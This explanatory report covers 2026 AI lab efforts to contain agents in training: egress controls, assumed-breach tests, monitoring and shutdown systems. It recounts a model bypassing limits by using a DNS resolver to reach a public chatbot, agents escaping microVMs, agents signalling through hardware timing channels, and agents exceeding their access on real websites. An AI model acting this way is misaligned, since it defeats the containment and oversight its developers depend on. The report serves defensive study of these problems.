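A virtual machine confines an agent's code, but the agent may still have a network connection, and most of the harm that agents did to outsiders in 2026 happened over one. Removing every connection would be safest, but models that will later search the web and operate online software need to be trained on those tasks. OpenAI includes them because training would otherwise differ too much from the work the models do afterwards.

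Since October, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models on a saved copy of the web. This removes much of the conflict between safety and usefulness. The computers that run the training still need some outside connections, and in tests, OpenAI found ways to misuse nearly all of these connections.

### Five levels of access

*Egress* is network traffic that leaves an environment. The table lists five ways to control it, from the loosest to the strictest.

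| Arrangement | What a model can practise | What stays reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Anything on the live web, including logins, errors and pages that change | Every public website and service |
| List of allowed destinations | Work on the listed sites | The listed sites, and anything they will publish or fetch for a visitor |
| Package mirror or web cache | Installing software and reading approved pages | The mirror or cache, and possibly the internet behind it |
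| Offline copy of web content | Searching, browsing and using replica websites | The services that keep the cluster running |
| Physical separation | The same, with material that staff carry in | Other machines on the separated network |

Open internet access gives an agent the most realistic practice, but its mistakes then affect real people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of mistake. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. None of the cases it describes came from training, but a training run would repeat similar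 tasks far more often, with nobody watching most of them.

Open internet access is also no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, though it was when AISI evaluated Claude Mythos 5 with an open connection, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A list of allowed destinations blocks most of the internet, but it doesn't control what an agent does at the sites it can reach. If a developer allows a code-hosting site so that agents can download libraries, and the site also lets visitors publish text and files, agents could leave notes there for one another, as they did on GitHub during AISI's evaluation. The developer could try to permit only downloads, but the German wiki that OpenAI's agents edited shows that separating reading from writing can be unreliable.

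A package mirror limits the environment's network access to one internal server. The mirror needs its own internet connection if it downloads new packages on request, as OpenAI's did. Staff can avoid this by filling the mirror in advance, but a missing package can then make a task impossible. That can also be a safety problem, since OpenAI's first message board began with an agent's search for a missing file.

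An offline copy can supply web pages to an isolated environment, just as a pre-filled mirror supplies software. The developer saves a large number of pages and builds a search index for them. A saved page can't take an order or publish a comment, so training an agent to do those things requires a working replica of the site. *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, gives the example of WebArena, an independent research project. WebArena includes a shop, a forum, a content-management system and a site for collaborative programming, all of which researchers can host themselves. If the task is to create a code repository, the grader checks whether a suitable repository exists on the replica site.

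Physical separation means that the cluster has no network link to the outside. The model could still practise on the same saved pages and replicas, so the extra strictness would have little effect on its training. The staff would be more affected, because they could no longer supervise the cluster remotely or send its logs elsewhere for safekeeping.

### Routes through permitted services

A firewall usually checks each connection separately. If a sandbox may contact a mirror, and the mirror may contact the internet, the firewall allows both connections, but together they form a transitive path out of the sandbox, like the one OpenAI's agents used in July.

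To find such paths, a team can draw an arrow for each permitted connection and follow the arrows outward from the sandbox. Every system along the way belongs in the threat model, even if nobody yet knows how to make it pass on a request. The number of services matters a great deal. Suppose that a sandbox can contact 20 services and that each has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that opens a route to the internet. The chance that at least one does is

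1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With ten services it would be about 40%. These invented figures show why removing services is worthwhile but unlikely to be enough.

An offline store lets a developer remove the live mirror and the live web cache, but other services are harder to remove. Huxiu reports that OpenAI keeps some outside connections for metrics, logs and identity. Operators use metrics, such as processor load and error rates, to notice failures.

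The other two connections support tamper-proof logs and short-lived credentials, two defences recommended earlier. Cutting the log connection would close one possible route but make it harder to see whether an agent had used another.

### The incident of 20 September 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company tightened security in its research environments after the attack on Hugging Face. Model-written code, and any software that a model's output might compromise, had to run in stronger sandboxes. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed the network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service could not by itself open a route to the internet.

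About a month later, a model in training reached the internet anyway. Its task was to identify a person from biographical details and clues about a blog. The search tools in the environment produced no match, so the model tried other search engines and then looked for any other connection. It found that the environment's DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, could still contact the internet, and it used the resolver to reach a public chatbot.

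The model asked the chatbot for the capital of France, received the correct answer, and then sent the clues about the person. Nobody had asked the model to test the network's limits. It never identified the person.

OpenAI called this "a gap in our controls over network restrictions", and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error. The August controls were meant to withstand the compromise of a service, but the model apparently didn't need to compromise one, because the resolver's settings already allowed outside contact. OpenAI had in effect assumed that a service for looking up names could not be used to exchange data with outside machines. A resolver is easy to overlook because almost all networked software uses one. In an offline environment, it could be set to reject every name that does not belong to an internal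 service.

The known consequences were minor. The model sent some task data to an outside service and got no useful help. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI nevertheless paused its most advanced training for 11 days, until 1 October. This implies that OpenAI stopped training within about a day of the incident, much faster than it responded in June.

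OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, during the pause, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The ideal is a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI describes this as something to work towards, so the resumed training had not already met that standard.

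Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing the August measures. It may not have been the only one, since Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when the article appeared.

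### OpenAI's October design

On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* set out a stricter design. All reinforcement learning for its frontier models now uses offline web content. Suppose that a model in this environment writes a program that tries to contact a live website. Huxiu's account of the design suggests what would stand in its way:

1. The model's search and browsing tools return only saved pages, so it has no approved way to load the live site.
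2. The program runs in a restricted container, which exposes only the files and processes that the task requires.
3. If the program breaks out of the container, it is still inside a lightweight virtual machine.
4. If it also breaks out of the virtual machine and takes over the physical server, firewalls beyond the server restrict its connections. Separate access rules limit which cloud services it can use.
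5. Monitoring software looks for unauthorised activity at every stage, and researchers can pause the run.

The fourth step is the outer network layer, which OpenAI designed to hold even if an agent takes full control of the host. It also addresses the September incident better than a stronger virtual machine would. The model did not break out of anything in that incident, so only a network restriction could have stopped it.

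The design lets agents share specified resources when a task calls for them to work together. OpenAI says the ban on live internet access will stay until better safeguards are in place.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. It also asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. They should allow only one outside connection, to the service that runs the model, and keep the keys to that service outside the sandbox. They should check these settings before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

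Testing a sandbox's connection before a run takes far less work than finding out afterwards that it was open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in the company's wider search of its past transcripts, a first scan for signs of internet access still left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review.

According to Constantin, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October. This ban is not equivalent to OpenAI's, which covers frontier training.

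### What the assumed-breach tests found

OpenAI had its strongest models, including the unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber, attack the new design. The agents tried to reach the internet, cross internal security boundaries, and communicate between tasks that the design keeps apart. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text that models process).

The agents had large advantages, including access to source code, configuration files and documents about vulnerabilities. To test the outer network layer, OpenAI built a separate copy of the environment and gave each agent full control of the host at the start, assuming that the agent had already broken out of the sandbox and evaded the monitoring. An agent's success would therefore show a weakness in the outer layer alone.

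The agents found three kinds of weakness:

Some agents combined several flaws to escape a microVM and run code on the host. Dinaburg's test, described in the previous section, involved only an ordinary virtual machine, so this result extends his concern to microVMs. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including gVisor, Kata Containers and the Linux kernel, which should help other organisations that use this software if they install the updates.

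OpenAI's agents found a flaw or a configuration problem in nearly all the services that the cluster is allowed to contact, and each of these problems gave limited access to the internet. For example, a metrics service could fetch outside addresses for an agent. The problem behind the July attack therefore remained in other services even after OpenAI had replaced the live web with saved pages.

Two agents in separate virtual machines, with no network connection and no file that both could write to, exchanged messages by affecting and measuring the timing of hardware in the physical computer they shared. When OpenAI began monitoring one such hidden channel, agents turned to others. Running the two tasks on different computers would remove channels that depend on a shared processor, but not those that use shared storage.

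Like the message boards, a hidden channel could let an agent in one rollout tell agents in other rollouts about a way out of the environment or pass them an answer, even though the channel itself does not reach the internet.

OpenAI says it has fixed the problems and now monitors the hidden channels. It reports that the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it does not know about. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, therefore treats sandboxes as one part of a wider set of defences. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and that the July incident showed that isolated environments are not enough on their own.

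### Why not unplug everything?

A user of the technology forum Hacker News responded to the design by asking why OpenAI didn't simply unplug the network cable. OpenAI says complete physical separation is not currently feasible because it needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments.

That is a good reason not to disconnect the existing cluster suddenly, but a weaker reason never to build one that can run without an internet connection. A developer could put the metrics, logging and identity services inside the separated network and have staff on site to watch them. Agents could still attack those services, but taking one over would no longer give them a route to the internet. The developer would have to maintain its own versions of services it now gets from outside, and would need a safe way to bring in new software and take out trained models.

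Separation would be easier to justify for a small cluster that tests the most dangerous cyber abilities than for all training, but the model would still have to run inside the separated network. Outside evaluators often have no copy of the model and have to contact the developer's servers, which is why Anthropic's guidance for evaluators permits that one connection. The Claude Cowork case showed that a connection to the developer's service can also be used to send data to a third party.

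### How much do such favourable tests show?

Another Hacker News user complained that OpenAI had given the agents all the tools and was now acting surprised. A third replied that a test of defences should favour the attacker. Huxiu also quotes a commentator who said the agents had escaped easily. This is misleading for the tests of the outer layer, because the agents began those tests with control of the host.

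Because of these advantages, the results are a poor guide to how often an ordinary training run would lead to an escape. To escape past the outer layer, an agent must take over the host and then get past the network controls. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one rollout in 10,000 takes over its host and that one in five of those then reaches the internet. One rollout in 50,000 would escape, or about 60 in three million. A test that starts with control of the host can help estimate only the one-in-five figure.

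That figure is still useful because a developer that waited for agents to take over a host unaided might see too few cases to learn anything about the outer layer before a more capable model arrived. The advantages are also less artificial than they may seem. Much of the software is open source, so an agent may already know the code, and in July agents found previously unknown flaws in a commercial product without any such help.

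The communication tests call for more caution because, in most of them, researchers suggested which agent should send the message or how to encode it. The tests show that the channels exist, but not that two isolated agents would discover the same channel and agree on a code without help.

OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, so outsiders have some reason to doubt the results. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, accepts that AI companies may exaggerate such risks but thinks that underestimating them could be worse. The September incident is useful evidence because it did not depend on a favourable test. The model found a way out during an ordinary search task, without any hints.

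### Does offline practice carry over to live work?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how well models trained on offline web content perform on the live web. With saved pages, a model can probably learn to choose search terms, compare sources and follow a long series of links as well as it could with live ones. It will get less practice with pages that change while it is working, unfamiliar login systems, and sites that block automated visitors. Replicas of websites can imitate some of these problems, but only the ones their developers anticipated and built in.

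If the store is missing a page that contains the answer, the task may be impossible, and the model gets practice in looking for ways round the restriction. This can begin as it did in the September task, where the model looked for outside connections only after the available search tools had failed. Before using a task, a developer should confirm that the saved pages are enough to solve it.

Offline training may also teach a model that nothing it does online has consequences. Claude Mythos 5 has already excused harmful acts on the grounds that a website was fake, and a model that has only ever used copies of websites would have more reason to make that mistake. Developers can penalise harmful actions on a copy as if it were the real site, but they would need to check whether the model stays cautious on live sites.

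That check is difficult without live access. If a developer keeps both training and evaluation offline, the model will first use the live web during internal work or when customers use it. Monitoring and production safeguards then have to catch any behaviour that did not appear in tests with saved pages and replicas.

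## What do these defences cost to run, and how are they checked?

Most of the defences described so far add little overhead once they are running. A microVM adds about an eighth of a second to the start of a rollout, and KNOX's extra checks took less than 1% of running time. In 2026, AI companies lost far more time by stopping training to install defences, and they now use a lot of computing power to monitor their models.

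### Pauses and delays

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release next. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many workloads involving cyber research or the unreleased model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

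Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns. The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It had also found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. That policy requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

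The pause in September was shorter but broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it was stopping all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models after two incidents that became public in late July. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

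| Company | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the next models for release | Two weeks in summer | Time to strengthen security and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence of alignment needed first |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A model in training had reached the internet |
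| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | Two incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

OpenAI wrote in August that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it did not give a figure. An outsider would struggle to estimate one, because processors that are not training one model can often be used for other work.

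Pauses also interrupt safety research, which needs the same models and clusters. Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. That removed a dangerous model, but it also prevented the outside investigators from running experiments on it.

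Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. He says no incident prompted the delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That cost could continue long after January.

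The delay may do little to reduce the wider danger. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response to Amodei from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped.

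Amodei says the delay is mainly meant to allow time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, which the estimate does not measure. Six weeks of good security work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities still arrived on the same day. Lifland also has a more ambitious goal of making the risk very small, which he thinks would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

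### The price of monitoring

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights), though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If 1,000 processors are generating rollouts, monitoring the rollouts takes about 200 more.

The 20% applies only to the compute being monitored. If a training run uses 60% of its compute to generate rollouts and the rest to update the model, monitoring every rollout would add 12% to the run's total compute. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

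The estimate also dates from August, when monitoring covered training and evaluation with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. By November, according to EconoTimes, monitoring covered all activity by OpenAI's frontier research models. The total cost has probably risen since August, unless the monitors have become cheaper.

Staff are another cost. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes more than four full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. A large AI company can afford that for several teams. The accounting company with the coding agent probably cannot, and would do better to have the agent stop automatically whenever an alert arrives outside office hours.

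### Safe tests and informative tests

Capability tests usually run with safeguards off because they can hide what a model can do. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe, so even a capable model could have scored badly with them on.

But the production setup also contains safeguards that have little to do with blocking exploits, and these seem to matter most for keeping the model in bounds. Attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure fell to under 1% of the baseline when OpenAI used its production Codex harness and instructions, and also when it used the production ChatGPT setup. Codex also has an optional mode in which a second model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions. When OpenAI ran preliminary tests on rollouts from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

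A developer can find out whether such safeguards spoil the measurement by running the test both ways. Suppose a model solves 60% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks with a minimal prompt and 58% with the production instructions. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 898) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

A two-point loss could easily be chance. The true loss could also be as large as about 6.5 points, so the developer would need repeated attempts to narrow the range. If the loss stayed small, the developer would have little reason to run most tests without the instructions. It could keep a few runs without them for comparison, inside its strictest sandbox.

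Instructions alone are not enough, though. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and 1% of them would be seven agents. It took only one agent to find the users' credentials and only one to upload the dataset that started the intrusion. Instructions can also lose influence during a long run, as Anthropic found when it moved a reminder only three turns back.

Internet access raises a similar conflict. According to OpenAI, AISI left its cyber ranges connected to the internet partly to make conditions more like a real attacker's. An offline test may therefore underestimate what a model could do. Evaluators can reduce this problem by supplying many common hacking tools in advance, but they will not anticipate everything an agent might look for online.

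### Testing controls after launch

A control that works at launch may not work a month later. OpenAI lists several ordinary reasons, including human error and apparently unrelated changes that together open a gap. Someone may also change a system without realising that its settings matter for security.

OpenAI writes down the properties that must always hold, such as "no sandbox can reach the internet", and has its own models keep trying to break them. It also uses simpler automated programs to check that individual controls work as intended.

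Testing more often greatly reduces the number of rollouts that start while a gap is open. Suppose a developer starts three million rollouts in 30 days, or 100,000 a day, and a gap opens at a random moment. With a weekly test, the gap stays open for three and a half days on average, and about 350,000 rollouts start in that time, compared with about 2,100 with an hourly test. These figures assume that the test detects the gap, which is more likely for a wrong setting than for an unknown flaw.

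Frequent attack tests on the scale of OpenAI's October exercise use a lot of computing power. The test agents also need containment at least as good as that of the agents whose sandbox they are testing.

OpenAI is also adding *tripwires*, decoys such as a fake password. No legitimate task requires touching one, so an alert is usually worth investigating. The absence of alerts is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because an agent may have taken a route without decoys.

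Before the summer, monitoring varied across OpenAI's research environments. The company is now setting a common minimum for records of logins, network traffic and administrative changes, and adding sensors to the host machines. Good records also help when the first investigation misses something, as happened with Anthropic's January incident.

### From alert to shutdown

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, its safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

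This makes uncertainty a reason to stop a run, reversing the default in June, when on-call staff understood much of what the agents were doing and let the run continue. The two periods add up to an hour, which would have been fast enough to interrupt most of the Hugging Face attack. It would have been less effective against the message board, where agents posted about 400 messages an hour at the start.

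The rule takes up a lot of staff time if the monitors are inaccurate. If they wrongly raised a severe alert for one rollout in 100,000, three million rollouts in a month would produce 30 false alerts, or about one a day. At one in 10,000 there would be about ten a day, each calling out three teams. Staff might then start dismissing alerts too quickly, and the 30-minute limit would give little protection.

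Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in September, monitoring flagged the unauthorised connection within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model kept running for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. If staff had followed the 30-minute rule exactly, the run would have stopped about 45 minutes after the breach.

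According to OpenAI's report on the incident, which IANS quotes, the company's safety case assumed that the model had no route to the live internet and that monitors would notice if it found one. The first assumption was false and the second apparently correct. Neither covers whether anyone could stop the run after detecting the breach.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that connects to every research workload that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Those 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, so a model could still run for an hour if the decision is slow. OpenAI has removed this delay only for cases where a frontier research model reaches the internet, when the system now pauses the work automatically.

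Control Room also stops output if it breaks down, so an agent gains nothing by disabling it. However, an accidental outage can interrupt research across the company. Regular drills would show whether the 35-second figure holds under load. The September failure is a good reason to hold them, since a shutdown system that nobody has used recently may have stopped working without anyone noticing.

Responders also need to be able to stop many runs at once, because when agents share notes, ending one run leaves its discoveries available to the rest. OpenAI is building tools to halt whole classes of evaluation. In August it was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people paged did not respond, and on clearer rules about who may order a stop.

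### Why two layers can fail as one

Suppose that a sandbox fails to stop one attack in 100, and that a network filter behind it also fails against one in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail against

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one attack in 10,000. This multiplication is the main attraction of defence in depth, because two mediocre controls can together be very good.

Now suppose that both layers rely on the same login service, and that half of each layer's failures come from an attacker taking over that service. Each layer still fails 1% of the time, so testing them separately would reveal nothing new. But whenever the service fails, both layers fail. The chance that an attack gets through is about

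0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005² ≈ 0.005

or one in 200, which is 50 times worse. Adding a third layer that relies on the same service would hardly change the result. It would help far more to make one of the first two layers independent of the service.

The probability that both layers fail is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. The second probability is 1% in the independent case and about 50% in the shared one. An assumed-breach test can measure it only if the test reproduces how the first layer would fail in practice. If the testers give an agent control of the host but leave the login service intact, the test will make the network filter look more reliable than it is.

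OpenAI's package server was a shared dependency of this kind in July. The company now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. It also warns that agents may attack the controls themselves, so the systems that detect an attack should not depend on those meant to prevent it.

The models may be a less obvious shared dependency. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the agent under test, the monitor and the automated attacker all come from one model family, they might miss the same things. The size of this effect is unclear, but it is a reason to keep some controls that don't involve a model, such as a firewall with fixed rules.

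### Who checks these figures?

Most figures in this section come from the companies concerned. OpenAI calculated its own monitoring overhead, measured its shutdown time and ran the experiments with its production harness. Outsiders have checked parts of its work. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings about the July incident as an adviser to OpenAI, and METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour.

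Outside testers can also find faults that a company's own staff miss. In earlier work on OpenAI's products, the UK AI Security Institute wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says it used some of the institute's attacks to make its monitoring more robust. But outside testing has its own risks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* notes that Meta, like Anthropic, reported incidents tied to tests run by Irregular.

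OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees those decisions. Employees can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident publicly, and the advisory group considers any disagreement. All of these bodies are part of the company, although the board committee is separate from its management.

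Legal requirements are more general. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out ways to meet them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with both laws. It leaves practices that go beyond the law to the Preparedness Framework, the policy behind the Astra pause. OpenAI can revise that policy, and said in August that it would.

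In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute offers to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. EconoTimes reports that the state wants a court order requiring safeguards. The number of incidents depends on what counts as an escape. If the court examines that number, the case could reveal records that no voluntary review has covered.

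Both companies have asked for more outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release, and to require developers to secure their systems. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include audits and evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. A September paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues that such embedded assessments can go deeper into risks that depend on a company's internal systems. An embedded evaluator could inspect the network settings and time a shutdown drill, whereas Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and an agreed list of seven questions.
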